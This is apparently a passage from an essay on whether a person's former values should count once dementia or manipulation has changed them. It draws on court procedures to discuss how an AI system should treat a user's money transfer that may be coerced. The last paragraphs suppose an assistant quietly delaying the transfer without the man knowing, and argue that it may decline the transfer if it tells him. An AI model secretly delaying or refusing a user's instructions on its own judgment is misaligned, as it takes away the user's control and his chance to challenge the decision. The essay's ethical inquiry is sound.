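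The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that only interests Ms Bell can still have matter. On another view, her former values count only once she has lost the ability to form certain attitudes. For the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they count once she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, which happens fairly early. For Agnieszka Jaworska, they don't count while Ms Bell can still care about something.

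Franklin-Hall finds it odd that, on Jaworska's view, Ms Bell's old wish about the heirlooms would stop mattering at 85, when she still cares about other things, and matter again at 88, when she no longer cares about anything. He proposes looking at each value separately. A former value loses its authority if the person has revised it, which they can do only if they can still understand why they held it. If dementia has destroyed that understanding, the old value still counts alongside present ones.

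This test would help with the prisoner if his old letters were found. If he could explain why he used to care about his friends and his work, and why he now thinks he was wrong, he would seem to have revised those values. If he could only repeat that his former self was selfish, his old values might still have a claim. But Franklin-Hall sets aside whether a person's values must also be free of manipulation, and the captors may have supplied the prisoner's reasons for revising his. The test can't help with the man from the sect, who has no former values to consult.

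### What an AI system could borrow from courts

Some court procedures would suit an AI learner. In Saikewicz, the judges wanted the patient's appointed representative to present every reasonable argument for treatment, whatever the representative thought. An assistant inclined to advise against the man's gift could likewise be required to make the best case for it first. In Doe, the judges there required detailed written findings because a judge who tries to write down a strong impression often finds that it doesn't hold up. A learner could record separately what it observed, what it assumed about the sect's influence, and what it would do if the evidence ran out.

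But a court's authority comes from procedures that protect the person, not from reasoning well. In Massachusetts, the person has a right to attend a full hearing and to have a lawyer, at public expense if necessary. Doe had three lawyers looking after her interests, and one of them appealed even though her parents, her doctors and the other two lawyers supported the order. When an AI system argues both sides of a question, the two arguments are not independent in this way, because the same training may have biased both.

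Formal safeguards can also fail. In D.E.'s case, the judge heard no witnesses, D.E.'s lawyer neither supported nor opposed the order, and the judge refused to suspend it while a higher court considered the questions. But the case at least left a public record that another court could examine. If an assistant quietly delayed the man's transfer, he might blame the bank and never learn that the assistant had made a decision he could challenge.

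Courts can act quickly, so urgency is not a good reason to leave them out. The judge in Saikewicz heard evidence and made an order 24 days after the diagnosis. An assistant with serious grounds to think that someone is coercing the man could tell him so and help him find a lawyer or apply to a court. If he refuses this help, the assistant can decline to make the transfer, but it should tell him it is declining so that he can go to the bank in person.
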